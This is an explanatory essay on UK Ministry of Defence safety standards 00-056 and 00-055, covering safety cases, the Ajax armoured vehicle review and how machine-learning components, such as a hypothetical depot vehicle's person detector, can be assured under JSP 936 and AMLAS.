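A contract under 00-056 has two boundaries. The scope of supply is what the contractor delivers, including documents. The scope of analysis is what the contractor must examine for safety, which can be wider or narrower than what it supplies. A company that fits new radios to an old ship may have to analyse how they affect equipment that someone else built. The maker of one sensor among many may analyse only part of its own product and leave the rest to the firm that integrates the sensors.

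The Ministry of Defence uses an off-the-shelf winch to explain why some manufacturers do not write safety cases. The winch's manufacturer knows that it can trap hands, lock or stick, and knows how much load it can carry, but does not know what the buyer will use it for. The manufacturer therefore supplies an information set safety summary, which lists the hazards, failure modes and limits for whoever builds the winch into something larger.

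If the winch goes into a lifeboat system, sticking could leave people hanging above the sea, while in a warehouse it might be a nuisance. The company responsible for the lifeboat system has to assess that risk in its safety case and compare the winch's load limit with the weight of a full boat. The safety case draws on summaries for the winch and the other components. The company may decide, for example, that reducing the risk of trapped hands as far as reasonably practicable means fitting a guard. If the MOD used the same winch to transfer stores between ships, the winch's summary would stay the same, but somebody would have to make a new safety argument.

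Behind these summaries is the information set, which is all the safety-relevant design and analysis data that the contractor holds. It must be complete enough for someone else to review the work and repeat it, and the contractor must keep it readable as software and storage media change. The evidence in the safety case comes from the information set. The MOD does not automatically receive either of them. What it usually gets is a set of summaries for different readers:

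| Document | Main reader | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Safety case report | The MOD official accountable for the purchase | Summarises the argument and evidence, including shortfalls |
| Information set safety summary | The integrator or operator | Gives the hazards, failure modes and assumptions needed to combine the item safely with others |
| Command summary | The person in charge of the equipment in use | Gives the limits for safe use |

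In principle, a reader can trace the complete safety case from the safety case report, but only with access to the case itself. The Ministry of Defence points out that if it wants to transfer support of the equipment to another company, the contract must explicitly provide for delivery of the safety case. A delivery team that overlooks this may later have to buy the case from the only company that has it, or pay the new company to reconstruct it.

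### Who judges the risk

The contractor makes the safety argument, but only an accountable person, a named MOD official, can judge that a risk to life is tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). One such person is responsible for the purchase and others for the equipment in use. Those responsible for its use may need a further safety case of their own if they use it in circumstances that the first safety case did not cover.

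The contractor and the MOD meet in a safety committee throughout the contract. The contractor usually understands the engineering best, and the MOD knows how its people use the equipment. The Nimrod safety case was written without that knowledge of how the equipment was used. The contractor must show the committee its data, and if the contract includes support, the committee must approve changes before anyone makes them.

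The contractor appoints its own safety auditor, independent of the teams under audit, to check whether they followed the safety management plan. The MOD may also appoint an independent safety auditor, who can assess whether the plan itself was adequate. If it does, the standard gives this auditor reasonable access to the information set. The ASEMS questionnaire invites bidders to propose a candidate and show that the candidate is independent of them. A supplier that suggests its own auditor has some influence over how rigorous the audit will be, and after QinetiQ's part in the Nimrod case the MOD has good reason to look for candidates elsewhere.

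### The six software objectives

Issue 5 of 00-055 sets six objectives for software. The Ministry of Defence's guidance leaflet *Benign Software* (2014) gave five principles; the sixth came later. The table applies the objectives, as listed in the Ministry's *Defence Code of Practice (DCOP) 109 Software and Programmable Hardware* (2026), to an invented example in which software controls the brake of the lifeboat winch.

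| Objective | In the winch example |
|---|---|
| 1. Define safety requirements that manage the software's contribution to hazards | The boat could fall, so the software must hold the brake unless an operator orders it to lower the boat |
| 2. Preserve the intent of those requirements as engineers break them down | The detailed requirements for sensors, timing and code must together still keep the brake on |
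| 3. Demonstrate that the software satisfies them | Tests and analysis show that the brake holds, including after a loss of power |
| 4. Identify and mitigate hazardous behaviour, including the use and generation of data | Engineers look for other dangers, such as a wrong figure for the boat's weight |
| 5. Match the level of confidence to the software's contribution to risk | The brake software needs stronger evidence than a program that counts how often the winch runs |
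| 6. Address the safety consequences of adaptive behaviour | This hardly arises, because the program does not change with experience |

The fifth objective depends on design integrity, meaning the rigour of the process that developers follow. Nobody can observe integrity in the finished product, so assessors have to infer it from how the developers worked. The current 00-056 sets no integrity levels of its own, because the MOD prefers contractors to use the scheme in whichever civil or international standard they adopt.

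Civil aviation's scheme starts from the severity of the hazard, while IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, starts from how much the system has to reduce the risk. Under the car industry's ISO 26262, developers also consider whether a driver could keep control. All three schemes use some version of the principle that two components can share a safety requirement only if they fail independently. If one component can cause an accident by itself, its developers must work to the level required for the worst such accident. Meeting that level costs less for a simple component, so designers need to decide early which component will have that role.

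### Agreeing an open standard and its gaps

The developer proposes an open standard to the accountable person and explains how it will meet the six objectives. The proposal then undergoes an independent technical evaluation. The MOD has already adopted IEC 61508, DO-178 for airborne software and DO-254 for airborne electronic hardware, the last two in combination with the aviation guide ARP4754. A developer that follows the MOD's published instructions for using these standards can skip the evaluation of the proposal, but not the later evaluation of the software itself.

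A civil standard rarely covers everything the MOD needs. The developer has to compare the two sets of requirements to find the difference, known as the "military delta". The civil standard may omit something, such as independent safety audit or protection against cyber attack. It may also conflict with military needs. For example, a safety feature that shuts a machine down at the first sign of a fault may be right for a factory but wrong for a vehicle under fire. Or the standard may require more than a limited military use justifies. For each shortfall, the developer writes a further safety requirement and shows how they will meet it.

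The Ministry of Defence then expects several kinds of evidence for munitions software:

- a safety management plan for the software, including safety-related test equipment and any items that the MOD supplies
- an analysis of how each function could fail and what harm could follow
- a justification of the chosen level of integrity
- a summary that links the claims about the software to arguments and evidence
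- every document that the open standard requires, with access to the evidence behind it

Countries and companies use different titles for these documents, and hardly anyone outside the MOD uses the term "programmable element" (PE). The code therefore advises buyers to specify the content they want instead of the title. For example, an American supplier asked for a "PE safety summary" could truthfully say it has never written one, even though it has a software safety case that would meet the buyer's need.

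According to the code, the two requirements that projects most often overlook before signing a contract are to agree on an open standard and to agree on the extent and depth of the safety evidence. Without the second agreement, according to the code, the evidence is likely to be poor or missing. The code applies only to munitions and gives no figures, so it cannot show how common the problem is elsewhere. But it comes from the regulator of these projects, and the omissions it describes in 2026 are much like those that grounded the Chinooks. The MOD's standard includes the necessary steps, but the MOD still has trouble getting its own projects to follow them.

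### Ajax: warnings inside the MOD

General Dynamics is building 589 vehicles of the Ajax family of tracked armoured vehicles for the British Army, which originally planned to deploy them at brigade level by 2020. On 5 November 2025 Luke Pollard, the minister responsible, declared that Ajax had reached initial operating capability, which a squadron needs before it can deploy on operations. Later that month, soldiers on Exercise Titan Storm on Salisbury Plain (35 in early accounts, 33 in later ones) reported symptoms consistent with injuries from noise and vibration, and the Army stopped the exercise after eight days.

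The day before the declaration, Pollard sought reassurance about this risk from the head of the programme, three senior generals and the National Armaments Director, who wrongly told him that the problems were in the past (Felstead 2026, *UK MoD to spend another £2.2 billion to fix Ajax*). Officials had called the vehicle "demonstrably safe", according to the UK Defence Journal's *Ajax programme boss sacked after safety failures*.

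A ministerial review reported in January 2026 that safety issues "were not elevated to an appropriate level" and that briefings had not covered the full breadth of the risks (Markson, 2026, *‘Angry is an understatement’*). The head of the programme lost the post, and Pollard withdrew the declaration. In April, Pollard (2026) told Parliament that Army investigators had found no single cause of the symptoms, but a combination of factors. Such a result is difficult to address by looking for the part that failed. The current 00-056 requires contractors to consider human factors and the harmful effects of equipment that is working normally, and both could matter in a case like this.

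Jonathan Simcock, an engineering and project delivery specialist, published a wider independent review on 30 November 2026. It found that when the minister declared the vehicles ready, they had many design and construction faults and were well short of the quality needed for real operations. Construction faults are a particular problem for a safety case, because an argument about a design applies only to vehicles built to that design. Standard 00-056 therefore requires a record of the build state of each item delivered.

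Simcock found no evidence that leaders had knowingly hidden safety concerns from ministers. He did find optimism bias, poor communication, and failures of listening and assurance, according to Fox and Lion's *UK adds £2.2bn to Ajax budget after safety review* (2026). *Troubled Ajax army vehicle programme had serious safety failures, review finds* (Lynch, 2026) also reports that soldiers had raised problems and the Army had not listened. These failings resemble the belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway".

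It was also the second such review, after the barrister Clive Sheldon's *Report of the Armoured Cavalry Programme (Ajax) Lessons Learned Review* (2023). Simcock wrote that Sheldon had seen many of the same shortcomings, and that they had returned under an entirely new leadership. He concluded that the causes were cultural and systemic. That conclusion is hard to dispute, since the MOD had in effect already tried replacing the people.

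A contract could have done little about these causes. Under the present 00-056, soldiers' symptoms would count as counter-evidence, and a contractor supporting the vehicle would have to review its safety case in response. But soldiers report to the Army, and a contractor can analyse only the reports that reach it. The Ministry of Defence acknowledges in 00-056 that the standard "cannot place requirements on the UK MOD", and describes safety culture as important but impossible to enforce through a contract. Warnings about Ajax reached the customer's organisation but not the person making the decision.

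The MOD accepted Simcock's findings and began to address the conditions that Pollard said had "weakened challenge" and "diluted concerns". On the day of the review it added £2.2 billion to the budget, taking the total above £8 billion. Most of the new money is for maintenance that the MOD had always planned, so the increase does not show what the safety failures cost. Limited training has resumed. General Dynamics now reports to the minister's office every 30 days on its efforts to improve quality. Although these reports come from the manufacturer, they give Pollard a source of information outside the group that reassured him in 2025.

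## Machine-learning components under the standards, 2021 to 2026

A contractor working to 00-056 has to state what each part of a system must do for safety, and then show that the part does it. This is difficult for a machine-learning (ML) component because nobody writes its instructions. Developers instead write a training program and give it examples, such as photographs with the people marked. The program adjusts a large set of numbers, called weights, until the model's answers mostly match the examples. The weights determine its answers, as lines of code do in an ordinary program, but engineers cannot read rules from them.

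In a hypothetical example, an uncrewed vehicle carries supplies around a military depot. A camera sends images to a machine-learning detector, and the vehicle brakes when the detector reports a person ahead. The safety requirement is that the vehicle must not hit anyone.

### Where the usual evidence runs out

Software engineers normally break a system requirement down into high-level software requirements, then into low-level ones, and link each of these to code and tests. They can point to the lines of the braking program that carry out each requirement, but they cannot break the detector's requirements down much further than "detect people", because no identifiable group of weights is dedicated to recognising someone who is kneeling. The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a department-wide policy usually called JSP 936, acknowledges that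 ML often breaks this chain at the low-level requirements. It is then hard to be sure that the software meets the higher-level ones.

The contractor must also validate its safety requirements as complete, consistent and unambiguous. A requirement to detect a "person" is ambiguous if it doesn't specify whether to include a soldier under a camouflage net or a mechanic whose legs stick out from beneath a lorry. Developers use machine learning largely because they can't list every way a person might look to a camera. In practice, the training photographs supply much of the specification. If they include nobody lying down, a requirement is missing, and no reviewer will find the gap by reading a document.

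Development rigour also provides less assurance than usual. Developers should review and analyse the training program like any other software, since an error there may spoil the model. But a faultless training program will still produce a poor detector from poor photographs. The engineers on SHOLIS, the helicopter advisory system, could prove that their code would never divide by zero, but nobody can express "no image of a person goes undetected" as a mathematical statement, so nobody can prove it.

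### The notes in Issue 8 of 00-056

The Ministry of Defence (MOD) kept these requirements in Issue 8 and dealt with machine learning in notes beneath them. If a contractor cannot trace a requirement into the software, it must preserve the requirement's intent, record its approach in the safety management plan, and provide alternative arguments that keep the hazard log valid. According to another note, lost traceability can seriously undermine the hazard log and therefore the safety case. The notes do not describe an adequate alternative argument, so the contractor and the MOD have to agree on one, as they did on how much software analysis was enough after the MOD withdrew 00-055 in 2005.

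Autonomous systems may behave unexpectedly because of how they work, so the contractor must analyse each surprise to decide whether it is part of the design or counter-evidence. If the depot vehicle stops for a scarecrow, the detector has probably erred on the safe side. If it drives closely past a man lying on the ground and happens to miss him, that is counter-evidence. Many cases will be less clear, and a team under pressure to deliver will be tempted to call them part of the design. Agreeing on the criteria before trials start would make it harder to misclassify them in this way.

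The notes also call automated logging a vital tool, since a vehicle operating remotely may have an accident that nobody notices. A detector that misses a person does not record them, so a log of its detections would omit the most important failures. The vehicle would have to keep the camera images, or readings from another sensor, for someone to check later. These records add to the information set, which in ML projects is already large and changes quickly. The MOD therefore asks contractors to plan early how to keep it accessible.

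Some detectors pass on a probability instead of a yes or no. The company that builds the braking system needs to know what a reading of 0.7 means and how reliable it is. According to the notes, such uncertain data increases the importance of the command summary, which gives the limits for safe use.

### Objective 6: software that adapts

Objective 6 of 00-055 requires the supplier to address the safety consequences of adaptive behaviour. However, its wording, as given in the Ministry of Defence's munitions code *Software and Programmable Hardware* (2026), does not specify a method.

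If the depot vehicle kept adjusting its model's weights using data from its rounds, after a week it would be running a model that nobody had tested. Two vehicles delivered on the same day would come to differ, and each vehicle's build-state record would no longer be accurate. The supplier would need to limit what the learning could change, or check every change before it took effect.

Stopping the learning before delivery is simpler. The Military Aviation Authority's *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025) recommends that early uses of ML in aircraft train on large, high-quality datasets and then keep the model fixed. It warns that safety functions which adjust themselves from real-time feedback would be very challenging to certify until engineers better understand how to assure them. Fixing the weights removes most of the difficulty that Objective 6 addresses,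 but the standard's other five objectives still apply to the model.

### JSP 936

JSP 936 governs MOD staff who develop, buy or use AI. It names 00-055 as the primary standard for software, with 00-056 also relevant because AI always works inside a larger system. It notes that ML is the only kind of AI that 00-055 addresses, so safety-related software using other kinds may need additional rules.

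A central concept is the operational design domain, the conditions developers designed an AI component for. For the depot vehicle these might be paved roads in daylight, without snow, at less than 15 km/h. Under JSP 936 a project must demonstrate performance across the whole domain, including its boundaries and unusual but realistic cases. It must also show that the AI behaves safely outside the domain, and monitor conditions during use. If the MOD buys a civil product, it must identify how military conditions differ. For example, a detector trained on warehouse staff in fluorescent jackets may perform much worse on soldiers in camouflage.

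Where developers cannot break down a high-level requirement any further, they must show that the training algorithm and the data requirements together meet its intent. The data should be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. Balance can mean including more examples of a rare case than occur in real life, so that the model learns to recognise it. The project must keep separate data for training, the developers' own tests and verification by a different team.

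The policy's sections on safety and assurance require projects to analyse risks specific to AI and include them in the safety case. The analysis should cover how people and other systems, including adversaries, might behave around the AI. The policy uses the term "assurance risk" for weaknesses in the assurance process, such as imprecise requirements, lost traceability and unpredictable behaviour. If these weaknesses create too much risk, the project must not use AI.

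In other cases the Ministry of Defence accepts that a system may tolerate some wrong outputs if the overall result is acceptable. A project may be able to argue that the AI is no riskier than the person or technology it replaces. For the depot vehicle, this would require good records of how often human drivers hit or nearly hit people. Averages could also mislead, because a detector might match the drivers overall but miss someone lying in the road, whom almost any driver would see.

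The policy's cover note calls it in many ways an "ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were still in development. Version 1.1 dates from November 2024, and the policy is due for review at least every two years. *Supporting Resources*, a web page produced with Dstl, the MOD's research laboratory, lists a Part 2 containing an ethical risk assessment toolkit, but the public cannot see it. Suppliers do have the AI Practitioner's Handbook from the Defence AI Centre. According to Whittaker's *AI and Defence*, the handbook has templates for "model cards", short documents that record a model's purpose, performance and limitations, and treats assurance as a repeated process.

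### Testing and development rigour

Two MOD documents appear to disagree about how much testing can show. JSP 936 accepts that it may be impossible to explain in human terms how a model reached a particular decision. It says that the system's performance is what matters, so testing and evaluation are critically important. The MOD can then judge the overall risk without explaining any single decision.

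The Ministry of Defence's munitions code rejects the assumption that testing alone will find and resolve bugs, because most programs are too complex to test completely. It calls a rigorous development process the "only viable method" of mitigating hazards caused by bugs in munitions software.

The code and JSP 936 conflict less than these passages suggest. The code is about programming errors and does not discourage testing, while the passage in JSP 936 is about explaining AI decisions. JSP 936 also requires considerable rigour in development, including justified design choices, controlled data and traceable requirements where these are possible.

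The code and JSP 936 still differ on learned components. Under the code, rigour means producing correct, unambiguous requirements and software that accurately implements them, and a learned component cannot fully provide either. A munitions supplier could follow the code carefully when writing its training software and still have little basis for trusting the weights. Under JSP 936, measured performance could make up some of the shortfall, but the policy does not specify how much.

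The Military Aviation Authority's position is closer to that of the munitions code. It considers it infeasible to test AI or other complex software in all foreseeable conditions, and it does not accept testing as a substitute for development assurance. It therefore wants designers to accept that the AI may behave anomalously and to mitigate the effects, for example with safety monitors built by traditional methods. This is the most practical of the three positions because it does not assume that either testing or rigour is sufficient.

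### How far testing can take the detector

If the depot vehicle's detector has a fixed probability *p* of missing a person in any one encounter, and the trials are independent, the probability of completing *n* trials without a miss is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is 1 in 1,000, this falls below 5% at 2,995 trials. About 3,000 trials without a miss therefore show, at 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below 1 in 1,000. The number of trials needed is roughly 3 divided by the rate to be shown, so a rate of 1 in a million takes about 3 million trials. If the detector misses once, the team would need about 4,700 trials in total to support the 1 in 1,000 claim.

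If each trial takes two minutes, 3,000 trials take 100 hours and 3 million take more than 11 years of continuous work. The lower target is achievable but too weak by itself. A vehicle that encountered 200 people a day and failed to detect 1 in 1,000 would miss someone about every five days. Some people would move out of the way and avoid a collision, but few depots would rely on that.

The calculation also requires independent trials. Three thousand frames from a video of one man crossing a road are closer to one trial than to 3,000, because whatever makes him easy to detect in one frame also applies to the next. The team would have to vary the people, clothing, postures, weather and light in proportions that match actual use.

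A change of environment invalidates the result for the same reason. The trials estimate the miss rate only for the mix of encounters that the team sampled. The vehicle might move to a base where 2% of encounters involve soldiers in white camouflage against snow, and the detector, with its weights unchanged, might miss half of them. The overall miss rate would then be 1 in 100, ten times the limit, even if the detector missed no one else. The original 3,000 trials could not have revealed this problem because they included no such encounters. The Ministry of Defence says more generally in 00-056 that a function harmless in one environment can become hazardous in another.

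A conventional backup can greatly reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose the vehicle also carries a laser scanner whose simple, hand-written software brakes when any object comes within stopping distance. If the scanner also misses fewer than 1 person in 1,000, and the two systems fail independently, both will miss the same person less than once in a million encounters. The team could support that figure with about 6,000 trials instead of 3 million, although two separate results at 95% confidence give only about 90% confidence in the combined figure.

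The weak point is again the assumption that the camera and the scanner fail independently. If dust blinds both in 1 encounter in 10,000, the combined miss rate is at least 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the calculated rate. The team would need to test specifically for shared causes of failure such as dust, fog and loss of power.

The scanner's greater advantage is that its software can meet 00-055 in the usual way. Engineers can trace its requirements into the code and develop it to the integrity level that the hazard requires. The safety case can then rest mainly on the scanner rather than the detector. However, this makes the vehicle less useful. It will stop for bushes as well as people, because the scanner cannot tell them apart, and it must drive slowly enough to stop within the scanner's range.

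### AMLAS, stage by stage

The best-known method for building the alternative arguments comes from the University of York, where researchers also developed Goal Structuring Notation. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages, each of which produces evidence and a section of the safety argument.

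1. **Scoping.** The team takes the safety requirements for the whole system and decides which of them the learned component must help to meet. For the depot vehicle, the team would decide how much of the job of avoiding people belongs to the detector and how much to the scanner.
2. **Safety requirements.** The team turns these into requirements that it can measure, covering both performance and robustness. The detector might have to find a person at 30 metres in 999 encounters out of 1,000, including in rain and when something hides half the body.
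3. **Data management.** The team specifies what the data must contain, collects it and checks it. Somebody should notice at this stage that none of the photographs show people lying down.
4. **Model learning.** Developers train the model, test it themselves, and record why they chose its design and settings.
5. **Model verification.** People with sufficient independence from the developers test the model against its safety requirements, using data that the developers have not seen.
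6. **Model deployment.** The team integrates the model into the vehicle, tests the complete system, and arranges for it to detect and tolerate the model's errors in use.

*Implementing requirements using ML*, which Dstl and York researchers wrote together, bases its last four stages on the life cycle in Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson. JSP 936 takes its four properties of good data from the same three authors. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) has mapped its assurance objectives for autonomous systems to those in AMLAS.

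AMLAS replaces the broken chain from requirement to code with a longer one, from requirement to data, from data to model and from model to test result. A reviewer can inspect each link, which is better than having only an accuracy figure. But the links are weaker than those in conventional software. Whether the data is complete remains a matter of judgement, and the same arithmetic still limits what the test results can show. AMLAS also depends on the hazard analysis of the whole system, so if that analysis misses a danger, a well-made argument about the detector will not reveal it.

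Barker, Groom and Hussain (2025), in *A Functional Safety Approach to Support Maritime Autonomy*, consider AMLAS not yet suited to the highest safety integrity levels. In their view, it concentrates on failures specific to ML, such as those from poor data, and pays less attention to systematic risks over a system's whole life. They are safety consultants proposing their own approach, but the Military Aviation Authority also treats AMLAS cautiously. It lists the method as guidance that applicants may consider when proposing how to assure an AI system, but applicants must still obtain the Authority's agreement.

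### Uncrewed ships and aircraft

Barker and colleagues apply IEC 61508 and IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI, to uncrewed vessels. The technical report sorts AI into three classes. Engineers can fully assure Class 1 with existing standards. Class 2 needs additional methods, which are available. For Class 3, such as a controller that keeps learning in open water, no accepted method reduces the risk enough.

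Their example is a collision-avoidance system that uses a deep neural network to identify objects. It belongs in Class 2 because the network does not learn at sea and radar provides a second source of information. They advise against relying on Class 3 technology alone for any safety function. A designer can bring such a system into a lower class by restricting its learning in service, having simpler systems check its decisions, or giving it a safe state to fall back to. They also recommend starting with close human control in limited conditions and relaxing the limits as evidence accumulates.

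The example is hypothetical, so it shows how to organise the evidence but not whether it could be obtained from a real ship. Barker and colleagues are right that 00-056 lacks detailed methods, but they overlook the notes in Issue 8 when they write that the latest version "does not address AI".

For uncrewed aircraft outside full certification, the Military Aviation Authority adjusts its scrutiny to the danger the aircraft poses to other people. A small drone over an empty range needs less evidence than a large one over a town. Adaptive safety functions would probably leave a gap in assurance, which operators might have to cover with manual overrides, "kill" switches or restrictions on where the aircraft flies. Like the scanner on the depot vehicle, these measures limit harm without requiring anyone to explain the model.

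### Retraining after delivery

A model with fixed weights may still be retrained during its service life. After the move to the snowy base, the depot vehicle's supplier would want to add photographs of soldiers in white camouflage and retrain the detector. Retraining can alter any of the weights, so the new model may be better in snow but worse at recognising people at dusk. In an extreme case, known as catastrophic forgetting, a model loses an ability it had before. JSP 936 therefore requires tests of both old and new behaviour after an update.

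Strictly, the 3,000 trials apply only to the model tested. A supplier that retrained every month and repeated all the trials each time would spend 1,200 hours a year on them. It could save time by running each new model on recorded images from earlier trials. But if the developers keep adjusting the model in response to the results, they gradually fit it to those recordings, and the score stops predicting performance on new people. Some of the verification data must therefore be new each time.

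Under 00-056, the contractor must also review the hazard analysis, the information set and the safety case after a change. The Ministry of Defence notes that change management needs greater emphasis where developers release new versions quickly. A contractor that installs an update must be able to restore the previous version, as far as is reasonably practicable. This precaution is valuable for a learned component, because the team may not discover until the new model is in use that it can no longer do something the previous version could.

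All of this depends on what the MOD has bought. JSP 936 advises buyers to consider access to the data and algorithms as well as the finished model, and to settle who owns them. *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), a brief from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that recent reforms have made British procurement faster but have not necessarily addressed what is distinctive about AI. It recommends redesigning contracts to fit how AI works. If the contract for the depot vehicle covered only the finished detector, the MOD would depend on the original supplier for retraining and would not have the photographs an independent reviewer would need to examine.
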